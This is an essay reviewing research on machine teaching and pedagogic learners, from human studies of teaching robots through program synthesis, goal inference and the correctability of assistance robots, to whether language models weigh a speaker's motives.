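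Having a large neural network's code isn't enough for a teacher to choose the best examples, because no simple formula gives the result of training. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that even a teacher who knew the network's size and settings would not know how to use them to pick examples. Language models that learn from a few examples in their prompt are also hard to teach because they make mistakes in reasoning. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, point out that most of the theory assumes a learner that reasons without mistakes, although both people and language models make them. Their teacher aims for a set of examples that will probably lead the learner to an approximately correct concept. This goal is more realistic, but the teacher needs an estimate of how often the learner makes mistakes.

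### How people teach a robot

People rarely choose examples for a machine by solving an optimisation problem. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one as graspable or not. They then held up cards to the robot and told it the labels, using as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but did not learn, so it was the same pupil for every participant.

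Since the cards lay along a line, the theory's best choice was to show the two on either side of the boundary. None of the 31 participants started with that pair. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. Participants used about eight cards on average. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

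Khan and colleagues found that people used three strategies to teach a robot which objects are graspable. Fourteen people began with a graspable and an ungraspable object, usually from the far ends of the line, and worked inwards. Another 14 went along the line from one end towards the other. The remaining three, all from the group that could speak freely to the robot, showed only graspable objects and explained what made them graspable. The researchers separated the first two strategies mostly by whether the first two cards had different labels, which is a rough test. They conclude that people teach from easy to hard, but fewer than half of the participants worked inwards from both ends, the strategy that best fits this conclusion.

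Starting far from the boundary can be rational if the learner might attend to the wrong feature. Objects differ in colour, weight and much else, and the learner doesn't know that only graspability matters. Khan and colleagues model a learner that picks at random among all the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples so far. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true threshold is at 1/2 on the relevant one. The teacher shows a positive example with value a on that feature and a negative example with value b. The learner's expected error is then

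R = [(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

The thresholds that fit on the relevant feature fill the gap a − b. The two objects also differ by chance on the irrelevant features, and c is the total length of those gaps. A threshold on an irrelevant feature is right only half the time, so the teacher wants a large share of the surviving thresholds to be on the relevant feature, even though some thresholds there are inaccurate.

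With no irrelevant features, c is zero and the best pair is right at the boundary. With ten features, c averages 3, and the best values are 0.94 and 0.06. The best first pair gives a small gain, with an expected error of 44 per cent compared with 50 per cent for a pair at the boundary. As the teacher adds examples, the irrelevant features soon drop out, because random values rarely separate all the positives from all the negatives. By the fourth pair, the model's best values are about 0.61 and 0.39, so the teacher should move towards the boundary.

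Khan and colleagues devised this explanation after seeing the results, and it depends on what the participants believed about the robot, which the experiment did not measure. The rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues gives it some indirect support. Teachers in that game had no irrelevant features to rule out, and they chose examples close to the boundary, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

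People also favor extreme examples when they teach other people. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared people's choices with several selection rules from machine learning. Their choices best matched a rule for picking examples that together represent the whole category, but people chose extreme examples more often than that rule did.

### Instructions derived from an algorithm

Measuring how far people fall short as teachers requires a learner that actually learns. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had 160 people teach a simulated robot a category of cartoon faces. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each. For example, a face was "angry" if it had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features. The robot kept track of every concept that fitted the examples and answered "not sure" unless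 all those concepts gave the same answer.

The best way to teach this learner is to start with one angry face, then show a second angry face with every irrelevant feature reversed. This proves in one step that none of those features matters. The teacher then changes one relevant feature at a time and presents each result as a face that is not angry. Four examples are enough to teach "angry face", even with 16 features.

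Half the participants received these steps as instructions. The others were only told that the best teacher would earn a bonus.

| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 80 |
| Taught the concept completely | 17 | 41 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Robot's average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

People without instructions often changed one irrelevant feature at a time. This would make sense with a human pupil, who might lose track of 14 changes at once, but it wastes examples on a program that can track them all. Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that the examples these people chose may have been the best ones for some other learner. The result therefore shows that people misjudged this learner, but it is weak evidence of how well they teach in general.

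The instructions were hard to follow, and only 17 people followed them perfectly, although 57 reported no problems. The negative examples caused the most trouble, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), an earlier and smaller study, had less encouraging results. In it, 24 people taught a physical robot to recognise a "house" made of paper shapes. Six taught it completely, using about twice the minimum of five examples. In an on-screen version, eight of 20 people taught the first concept completely without any advice. Ten people received the optimal strategy before teaching a second concept. Three of them taught it completely, and only one did so with five examples. The strategy did make the robot learn faster from the first few examples. Asking people to use fewer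 examples hardly changed which ones they chose.

For many learners, nobody knows an optimal procedure, so the 2014 study also tested looser advice to vary the positive examples and choose negative ones that are nearly positive. This helped with the faces, but less than the exact steps did. In another task, people taught a program to recognise polar bears from a pool of 50 photographs. The program compared pictures only by colour. People given the advice showed it more animals in snow, and their programs were more accurate after five examples, though both groups' programs ended up close to perfect. People given the advice also tended to show it a particular panda, which looks similar to a polar bear to a person but not to the program.

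Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested more intensive training on 20 novices, who taught a robot arm to reach a point by scoring eight of its movements. Half practised with the ideal score on display and half without it. Some ideal scores were counterintuitive. One large movement that reached the target got the lowest score, because the formula penalised large movements to keep the arm's path smooth. Sun and colleagues report that the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on the practised skill and by 70 per cent on a new one, reaching a line. With ten people in each group, these figures are rough, but the improvement on the new skill suggests that the guided novices had learned something about how to teach this robot, not just the right scores for one task.

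Another solution is for the teacher and the learner to divide the work. People in the paper-shapes study chose positive examples fairly well and negative ones badly, so Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the teacher should supply the positives and the robot should ask about the rest. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) shows mathematically why this could work. Suppose the positive points form a short interval on a line. A learner that asks questions has to keep asking about points until it finds a positive one, which could take about 2,000 questions if the interval covers a thousandth of the line. After that, it finds both ends quickly by bisection. If a person gives it one clear positive example, it can skip the initial search. The learner's questions also protect against bad teachers, who might otherwise keep giving examples that don't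 narrow down the boundary.

### Examples that neural networks choose for each other

When both teacher and student are neural networks, the teacher can learn exactly what its student needs, but people may not understand the examples. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained pairs of networks in which the teacher gave examples of a concept and the student had to name it. When they trained both networks together, the student could work out a rectangle from two points, but the points had no obvious relation to the rectangle. The networks had developed a private code of the kind theorists try to exclude. The training would not stop such a pair from using a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog".

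Milli and colleagues avoided this by first training the student alone on random true examples of each concept, then freezing it and training the teacher to choose examples for it. Because the student had learned that points come from inside the rectangle, the teacher had to use such points, and it learned to choose opposite corners. This procedure corresponds to one round of the reasoning between teacher and learner in Shafto and colleagues' model. It did not work if the student kept learning alongside the teacher, even when the student had first trained on random examples.

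The same change helped with concepts such as "red", where the pictures in a good pair share only their colour. The teacher trained second chose such pairs 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for random choice and 0 per cent for the jointly trained teacher. For categories of animals, it chose good pairs every time, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape", while the jointly trained teacher never did so more than 20 per cent of the time.

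Milli and colleagues then showed the second kind of teacher's examples to people. In one test, 60 people learned categories of lines that clustered around two different lengths. They got 18 per cent of the categories right with the teacher's examples and 8 per cent with random ones. In the other test, 80 people learned picture concepts and then classified new pictures. Their accuracy was 76 per cent with the teacher's examples and 71 per cent with random ones, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers did not test the jointly trained teacher's examples on people, so the only evidence that people can't understand them is that they don't resemble what a person would choose.

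The gains were small partly because the student network had learned that each category of lines had two clusters, while many people seem to have assumed only one. The teacher gave one line from each cluster, and these people seem to have concluded that lines of intermediate length also belonged to the category.

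## Learners built to assume a helpful teacher

Machine teaching fits the examples to the learner. The reverse approach lets people choose examples as they would for another person, and changes the learner to draw conclusions from their choices. Researchers have mostly built such learners by turning psychologists' model of a human pupil into a program. Many call these learners "pragmatic", a term from linguistics for what psychologists call "pedagogic".

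### From a literal learner to a pedagogic one

To build a pedagogic learner, an engineer starts with a literal learner, which divides its belief among all the rules that fit an example. The engineer then adds a model of a teacher who knows how this learner works and prefers examples that raise its belief in the right rule. Inverting the teacher model with Bayes' rule gives the pedagogic learner. These steps follow the equations of Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths but stop after one round.

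Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, give a case small enough to check by hand. It has four rules for strings of 0s and 1s:

- Rule A accepts a single 0 and nothing else.
- Rule B accepts one or more 0s followed by a single 1.
- Rule C accepts two 0s followed by one or more 1s.
- Rule D accepts one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, or none.

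The teacher may show one of the strings 01, 0, 001 and 00, provided the rule accepts it.

Suppose the teacher shows 01. Only rules B and D accept it, so the literal learner gives each a probability of 1/2. A teacher of B could have shown 01, which leads the literal learner to give B a probability of 1/2, or 001, which leads it to give B a probability of 1/3. The teacher chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so it shows 01 with probability 0.6. A teacher of D could have shown any of the four strings and would choose 00 most often, because no other rule accepts it. It shows 01 with probability 0.21. The pedagogic learner therefore gives B a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.21), or 0.74.

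| String shown | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 50% → 74% | 0 | 50% → 26% |
| 0 | 50% → 82% | 0 | 0 | 50% → 18% |
| 001 | 0 | 33% → 26% | 33% → 65% | 33% → 9% |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% → 100% |

Each cell shows the literal learner's belief before the arrow and the pedagogic learner's after it. The pedagogic learner believes less strongly in rule D wherever another rule is also possible, because a teacher who meant D would probably have shown 00.

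### Lessons about text patterns

Long Ouyang and Michael Frank tested a learner that assumes a helpful teacher in *Pedagogical learning*, using lessons written by people. They recruited 40 people online and used the data from 39. Each person wrote examples to teach a friend four patterns: three or more a's and nothing else, exactly five digits, anything that ends in s, and anything inside square brackets. They could give as many strings as they liked and marked each as fitting the pattern or not.

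The lessons contained between 1 and 13 examples. Teachers often gave near misses, such as "[re7a8" for the bracket pattern. Many were light edits of a string that did fit. For example, 1234A might follow 12345, or "dog" might follow "[dog]". When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of edits, they found 3.27 groups per lesson, compared with about five expected by chance. The string that fitted the pattern came first in 102 of 130 groups. Teachers in the rectangle game, by contrast, had placed negative examples near the boundary but not near the positive ones.

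These lessons were very different from the independent random draws that most learning algorithms assume. Teachers also mislabelled 6.6 per cent of the strings.

Ouyang and Frank then compared a literal and a pedagogic learner on the lessons. The literal learner favored short rules and allowed for some wrong labels. The model teacher favored lessons with few, short examples, as long as they led the literal learner to the right rule. In the best reported case, accuracy was 0.25 for the literal learner and 0.8 for the pedagogic one. The pedagogic learner was no better when the literal learner inside it tolerated so many errors that it hardly learned anything, or when the teacher's strictness, α, was 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used throughout. Ouyang and Frank suspect that real teachers are stricter than that.

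The learners had only three candidate rules for each problem. For the five-digit pattern, the alternatives were "any five characters" and "any number of digits". People who received the same lessons considered many other rules, including one in which the digits had to increase. A computer can't list every lesson a person might give, so the researchers limited the model teacher to lessons that people had written for the three rules, including the lessons used in the test. The experiment therefore shows what a learner can gain if it already knows the likely lessons, but not how it could discover them for a new subject.

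Ouyang and Frank also warn that wrong labels could especially harm a pedagogic learner, because it treats every example as chosen for a good reason. Their learner doesn't directly use the order of the examples or the pairing of near misses, so it may have missed some of the information the teachers provided.

### Programs from a few examples

Pedagogic learners are most developed in program synthesis, in which a computer finds a program that does what a user wants. Users often describe the task with examples. In Microsoft Excel, someone can type "G" next to "Gordon Freeman", and the FlashFill feature infers that it should extract the first letter of each name in the column.

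Many programs usually fit the examples a user gives, so a synthesiser needs some way to choose among them. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system whose designers made it avoid programs that contain fixed text. Given "Richard Feynman" and the result "Mr Feynman", it therefore took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Engineers can fix such failures by writing better preferences by hand, but Pu and colleagues derived the preferences from a model of a user who chooses informative examples, without training on any human data.

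They tested this with patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7-by-7 grid. The synthesiser considered 17,976 patterns. Forty-eight people each tried to convey ten of them to a literal synthesiser and to a pedagogic one, which they knew only as a white robot and a blue robot. Participants placed one symbol at a time, and the robot showed its best guess after each. With the pedagogic synthesiser, people needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average, roughly five instead of eight, and 77 per cent of them found it easier to work with.

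Several users explained that the blue robot could infer the size of a pattern from its corners, as people do in the rectangle game, but that they had to put pebbles around the outside to show the white robot where the pattern stopped.

A well-chosen prior might have achieved much of this. Pu and colleagues compared their pedagogic synthesiser with one that had a handwritten preference for simple patterns. They used their model of an informative user to choose the symbols. The pedagogic synthesiser needed 3.3 symbols on average, and the other needed 3.8.

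### Making the inference affordable

Exact pedagogic inference is slow. For each candidate program, the synthesiser has to calculate what a user would have shown, which means considering every possible example. For each example, it has to calculate what the literal learner would conclude, which means considering every program again. The work therefore grows with the number of examples multiplied by the square of the number of programs. Pu and colleagues reduced this work in 2020 by storing in advance which programs fit which examples, but this is possible only if the computer can list them all.

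One shortcut is to reason about the parts of a program separately, for instance by treating the left edge of a grid pattern as independent of its colours. In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) tried this on the examples recorded in the grid study. The shortcut made the literal synthesiser more accurate, perhaps because people also think about one edge at a time, but it made the pedagogic synthesiser less accurate than the exact version. A version that used a neural network did worse still, and the researchers suspect that the network's small errors built up when the synthesiser combined the parts.

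Pu and colleagues found a better shortcut in 2024. They ran the slow calculation beforehand on simulated lessons and condensed the results into a single ranking of all programs. A fast literal synthesiser then finds programs that fit the examples, and the ranking picks one. In a trial with 3,500 text patterns, eight people each tried to communicate four patterns to both kinds of synthesiser. The version with the ranking got 93.75 per cent right, and the literal version got 65.63 per cent. On earlier tasks small enough for the exact calculation, the ranking was over 100 times faster.

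The table of 0s and 1s shows that a fixed ranking can work because each rule has a score that doesn't depend on the string. The score is one divided by the sum of the literal learner's beliefs in that rule's column, which gives 2 for rule A, 1.2 for B, 3 for C and 0.43 for D. The pedagogic learner's beliefs in any row are the scores of the rules that accept the string, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. For the string 01, B gets 1.2/(1.2 + 0.43), which is again 74 per cent.

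Pu and colleagues prove that such a ranking always exists when the teacher gives only one example, however many rounds of reasoning follow. In that case, a pedagogic learner is a literal learner with a different prior, one that favours rules for which few good examples exist. With several examples, the best order can depend on which ones the teacher gave, so a fixed ranking is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one. On recorded examples that people gave to the pedagogic grid synthesiser, the exact calculation recovered 92 per cent of the patterns, a neural network trained to score programs recovered 87 per cent, and one version of the ranking recovered 50 per cent.

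There are far too many realistic text patterns to list, so Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, trained neural networks to choose and interpret examples pedagogically. One network wrote examples for a given pattern, and another guessed the pattern from examples. Both first trained on random examples. Then, for each of about a thousand patterns, the first network proposed examples and the second proposed rival patterns. The researchers used a small table like the one above to pick the most informative example, and repeated this until they had a complete lesson. Both networks then trained on these lessons, and the cycle ran five times.

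Eleven people then made 340 attempts in total to communicate patterns to three versions of the guessing network. The version trained on simulated lessons, made up of informative examples, succeeded 66.1 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent for the version trained only on random examples. A third version, fine-tuned on lessons that people had written for 400 patterns, reached 58.7 per cent. The gap between the first and third versions is within the margin of error, so the simulated lessons were about as useful as the human ones.

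This network does not explicitly reason about a teacher when used. But unlike a classifier that trains on a single lesson, it trained on thousands of lessons, each paired with the right pattern, so it could learn how the teacher chose examples. Ordinary training can therefore produce something close to a pedagogic learner if enough of the training material consists of complete lessons paired with what they are meant to teach.

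### Demonstrations meant to teach

People also teach by demonstration, which gets something done while showing how to do it. A robot that learns from demonstrations often has to infer the goal behind them. In what engineers call inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes someone's actions and looks for the rewards that would make those actions sensible. The usual algorithms are literal learners, since they assume that the person is only pursuing the reward.

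*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) tested whether people act differently when they mean to teach. Sixty people moved around a grid towards a goal worth ten points. Orange, purple and cyan squares could each be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Stepping on a dangerous square lost the player two points. Everyone was told which colours were safe, and everyone played for points. Half also knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

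People who were only playing took efficient routes. Those who were teaching made detours through several safe colours and moved back and forth over the boundaries between them. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for people who were only playing, but still earned as many points for themselves. In a companion experiment with three possible goals, people who were teaching more often took the route that ruled out the other goals.

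Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-grid demonstrations to a standard literal algorithm, which recovered the rewards better from teaching than from ordinary play. This makes sense because someone who walks straight to the goal may never step on a safe orange square, which leaves the algorithm with little evidence about orange. A literal learner can therefore benefit from human teaching even if it isn't built to assume that anyone is teaching.

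Teacher and learner can also adapt to each other when both are machines. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks. If a red and a green block lie close together and the teacher wants the blue block next to the green one, moving the blue block would leave the goal unclear, because it would end up near both. A good teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one. The researchers rewarded the teacher and the learner for movements from which each could have guessed its own goal. This pair learned faster than a pair without these rewards, especially from few demonstrations. The "pragmatic" learner contains no model of a teacher. It only practises making its own goals recognisable, which helps it recognise the teacher's.

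### The case for a literal robot

A pedagogic robot should do even better than a literal one with people who teach, but it may go wrong with people who don't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied which mistake is worse. Write H0 for a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, and H1 for a pedagogic human, who tries to inform a literal robot about it. R0 and R1 are robots that assume H0 and H1 respectively. U is the payoff, which human and robot share. Milli and Dragan prove that

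U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one line for each sign:

1. R1 is the best possible response to H1, so no other robot does better with H1, including R0.
2. H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, because H1 adapted to R0.
3. R0 is the best possible response to H0, so R1 can't do better with H0.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof assumes that each robot uses its model perfectly and that real people behave exactly like one of the two models. It requires much less of the humans, since the pedagogic human need not be an ideal teacher and only has to do no worse than the literal human when paired with the literal robot.

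Milli and Dragan illustrate the problem with a robot that watches someone walk and must learn whether it may step on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand and the robot sees the human use the pavement, a robot that assumes a literal human believes with probability 2/3 that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes a pedagogic human is certain of it.

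To put numbers on the four pairs, one can take the gap between 1 and the robot's belief in the truth, square it, and average over the possible walks:

| Human | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

This order matches the theorem's. But the two mismatched pairs in the theorem have different humans, and the literal robot has the better teacher. A designer can't usually choose the human, and needs to compare the two robots with the same people. In this example, choosing the pedagogic robot over the literal one reduces the error by 1/18 with each pedagogic human and increases it by 1/12 with each literal one. The pedagogic robot is therefore better on average if more than 60 per cent of people are pedagogic. The threshold could be much lower or higher for other tasks,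 and the theorem doesn't limit it. The theorem does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case. This is a good reason to prefer it when mistakes are dangerous, but a weaker one when they are easy to correct.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on the demonstrations from the coloured grid, and the result is stronger evidence against the pedagogic robot than the theorem is. They used a model of teaching that Ho and colleagues had already matched to human behaviour, in which a person values both earning points on the grid and increasing a literal robot's belief in the truth. With simulated people who followed this model, the pedagogic robot guessed the rewards more accurately than the literal one. With the real people who had tried to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

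Some of those people may not have been teaching much. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the group that only played for points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. When they simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the rest of its loss with real people must come from other differences between them and the model, which nobody has identified.

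### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pedagogic robot by giving it a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic moves. This model predicted the moves of the teaching group far better than either pure model did, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve. The reason is that predicting behaviour from a known goal and inferring the goal from behaviour are different tasks. For a behaviour b and a goal g, the rules of probability give

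P(b | g) · P(g) = P(g | b) · P(b)

P(b | g) is the model's prediction, and P(g | b) is the inference the robot needs. P(b) is how common the behaviour is regardless of the goal. A model can therefore improve its predictions by estimating P(b) more accurately, which doesn't help the robot tell one goal from another.

A small example makes the difference concrete. There are two goals and three behaviours, and a data set of nine cases. People with goal 1 show behaviour x twice and y once. People with goal 2 show y twice and z four times. Two models agree about goal 1 and differ about goal 2:

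| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine behaviours a combined probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, about 0.0033, which is four times the second model's figure. For inference, only the three cases of y matter, because x and z give the goal away. With both goals equally likely beforehand, the first model assigns each goal a probability of 1/2 after y, so its combined probability for the three true goals is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model assigns 1/3 to goal 1 and 2/3 to goal 2, which gives (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, apparently a misprint, since that would give 0.099 and contradict their claim.)

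The worse predictor does better here because its error offsets a second error that both models share. They treat the goals as equally common, although goal 2 accounts for six of the nine cases. With the correct frequencies, the first model would score 0.148 and the second only 0.128, so the example doesn't show that inaccurate models are better in general. It does show that correcting one wrong assumption can make a robot perform worse if another remains, and a robot that learns from people will usually have several.

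Other work on inferring goals gives mixed evidence on how much such errors matter. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), misunderstanding how people were irrational reduced a robot's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further off. A robot that assumes the person plans ahead then infers that they don't care much for the large reward. Literal robots can make this error too, because they also rely on a theory of how people behave.

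Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that very small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), some mistakes about what a person could have done are much less harmful than others, so a designer who is unsure can lean towards the safer ones, for example by choosing a literal robot.

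The same risk exists for learners that adjust parameters step by step. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a method by Yuan and colleagues in which each update compares the teacher's example with others the teacher could have picked. If the real teacher chooses differently from the assumed one, the method can lose its advantage over treating the examples as ordinary samples.

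### Why synthesis gains and goal inference loses

Pedagogic program synthesisers have beaten literal ones in several trials with people, while the pedagogic robot on the coloured grid did not. Users of a synthesiser see its guesses and can learn what it responds to, which probably explains some of the difference but can't explain all of it. Pu and colleagues replayed examples that people had given to a literal synthesiser, so nobody could have adapted to the pedagogic one. The exact pedagogic synthesiser still recovered 75 per cent of the grid patterns, compared with 64 per cent for the literal one. For text patterns from a study by Priyan Vaithilingam and colleagues, the figures were 88 and 28 per cent.

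These results are consistent with the theorem that a pedagogic learner never beats a literal one with a literal human, because the people were not literal in the theorem's sense. A literal user would pick true examples at random, but Vaduguru and colleagues found that users choose informative examples even for a literal synthesiser. This is unsurprising, since the grid study asked them for a few, strategically placed symbols. Those users only had to communicate. On the coloured grid, by contrast, each step also earned or lost points, so the robot had to tell which steps carried a message and which were merely convenient. The people were also addressing another person, and they got no feedback.

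A wrong assumption about the teacher can do more harm to some learners than to others. A pedagogic synthesiser considers only programs that fit every example, and uses its assumption about the teacher to choose among them. If it chooses badly, the user can add an example that rules out the mistake. When a robot infers a goal from imperfect behaviour, every goal remains possible to some degree, and small errors in the model can add up over a long series of moves. But the synthesiser's advantage depends on correct labels. A single wrong label makes a strict synthesiser rule out the right program for good, and 6.6 per cent of the labels in Ouyang and Frank's lessons were wrong.

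Feedback may also change the argument for robots. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top, or another shape, which needs both at the side. Someone who wants the L can place either block first, so a block at the side is only weak evidence against the L. If the robot initially gives the other shape a probability of 0.2, seeing a block at the side raises this only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the L. A literal robot that initially gives the other shape a probability below 1/3 will build the L whatever the human does.

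The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the L would have placed the top block to make this clear, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, when the human loses nothing by sending such signals, one round of this reasoning is enough for the pair to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They conclude that a pedagogic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

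More control helps only people who know the signal. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the L, 20 per cent want the other shape, and the robot's initial belief matches this. If people place blocks without thinking about the robot, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20 per cent of the time. The pedagogic robot does so 40 per cent of the time, because half of those who want the L happen to start at the side. If people use the signal, the pedagogic robot makes no mistakes, while the literal robot is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. The two robots do equally well if half the people use the signal. People who worked with the grid synthesisers became more efficient with practice, so they might learn a robot's signals too, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation.

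## Whether language models infer why an example was chosen

The learner in *Pedagogical learning* has a built-in model of a teacher. A general language model does not, but it may have learned from its training text how people choose examples, and it could use this knowledge when it reads a prompt. It could also use it during training, where a clue about why an example is in the data might change what the model learns from it, but testing this would require separate experiments.

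### Examples in a prompt

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths showed people the same three lines, described either as a teacher's choice or as random, and people drew a narrower conclusion when told that a teacher had chosen them. The most direct test would be to repeat this experiment on a language model. No published study appears to have done this, so it remains unknown whether a model would respond the same way.

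People who hear that crows and peacocks share some property think it fairly likely that all birds have it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) describes how their confidence drops if they also hear that rabbits have the property. The fact about rabbits is no evidence against the conclusion, but a listener who wonders why the speaker mentioned it may decide that the property has little to do with birds. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-4 matched people's judgments on most arguments of this general type, and that the one notable exception was this drop in confidence. The finding is only weak, indirect evidence about whether current models infer why an example was chosen, because they are far more capable than GPT-4 was and people's confidence may drop for other reasons.

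### What models make of a speaker's motive

Researchers have done much more work on whether models take account of a speaker's motives, an ability that psychologists call vigilance. It requires nearly the same reasoning as learning from a teacher, except that the speaker may not be trying to help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model in which the speaker wants to maximise

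R = λ · R(listener) + (1 − λ) · R(speaker)

The two terms on the right are what the listener and the speaker gain from the listener's action. λ measures the speaker's benevolence, and a speaker with λ = 1 is a helpful teacher. The speaker favours statements that lead a literal listener to actions with a high R. A vigilant listener uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the statement.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer gains one point if it is good and loses one if it is bad. The speaker can recommend the product or stay silent, and may earn a one-point commission on a sale. The speaker recommends it with probability proportional to e^(2R) and stays silent with probability proportional to 1.

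| Speaker | Recommends a good product | Recommends a bad product | Belief that a recommended product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the buyer | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Cares equally about both, no commission | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Cares equally about both, commission | 88% | 50% | 64% |
| Cares only about the commission | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Wu and colleagues asked ten models to judge options in finance, real estate and medicine. The people recommending the options differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. The researchers also asked each model how much it trusted the speaker and how strong the incentive was, put those answers into the formula, and compared the result with the model's judgments. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91 for four large models, including GPT-4o. They were lower for three models trained to reason at length (0.33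 to 0.72) and for three small ones (0.29 to 0.61).

This ability mostly disappeared with real advertising. When Wu and colleagues gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, no correlation was above 0.2. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at best. The models also did better on short transcripts than on long ones. The prompt in the first experiment had stated the incentive, but here a model had to notice it among everything else the speaker talked about, just as it would have to notice on its own that a set of examples came from a teacher.

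Another of their experiments comes closest to the missing test with identical examples. Two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player has a harder picture with the same answer and sees a number from the first player, which is either advice the first player chose to give or an answer the second player "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing both parts, changed their estimates less after advice than after spying, as people do, and more when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. But the first player could advise a number that differed from its real answer, so the evidence was not identical in the two conditions. The experiment also measures how much a model trusts a number, not what it infers from the choice of an example. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to translation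 lessons and also reports a smaller shift after deliberate feedback than after an accidental glimpse, but has the same limitation.

### Recognising bad evidence without using it

Newer models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the most informative cases, one source disagreed with the other three and supported its figure with an impossible statistic. In one scenario, a study of 2,400 customers reported that 75 per cent had stayed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample of that size gives an interval of about 3.5 points.

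When asked to review the statistics in this claim alone, all six models identified the exact flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. They also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific error. Even when asked for a review, the models mostly missed a subtler error in a marketing scenario, a p-value too small for the method. In the chat, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. The models questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning 12 to 29 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but still relied on the source in roughly half of those cases or more.

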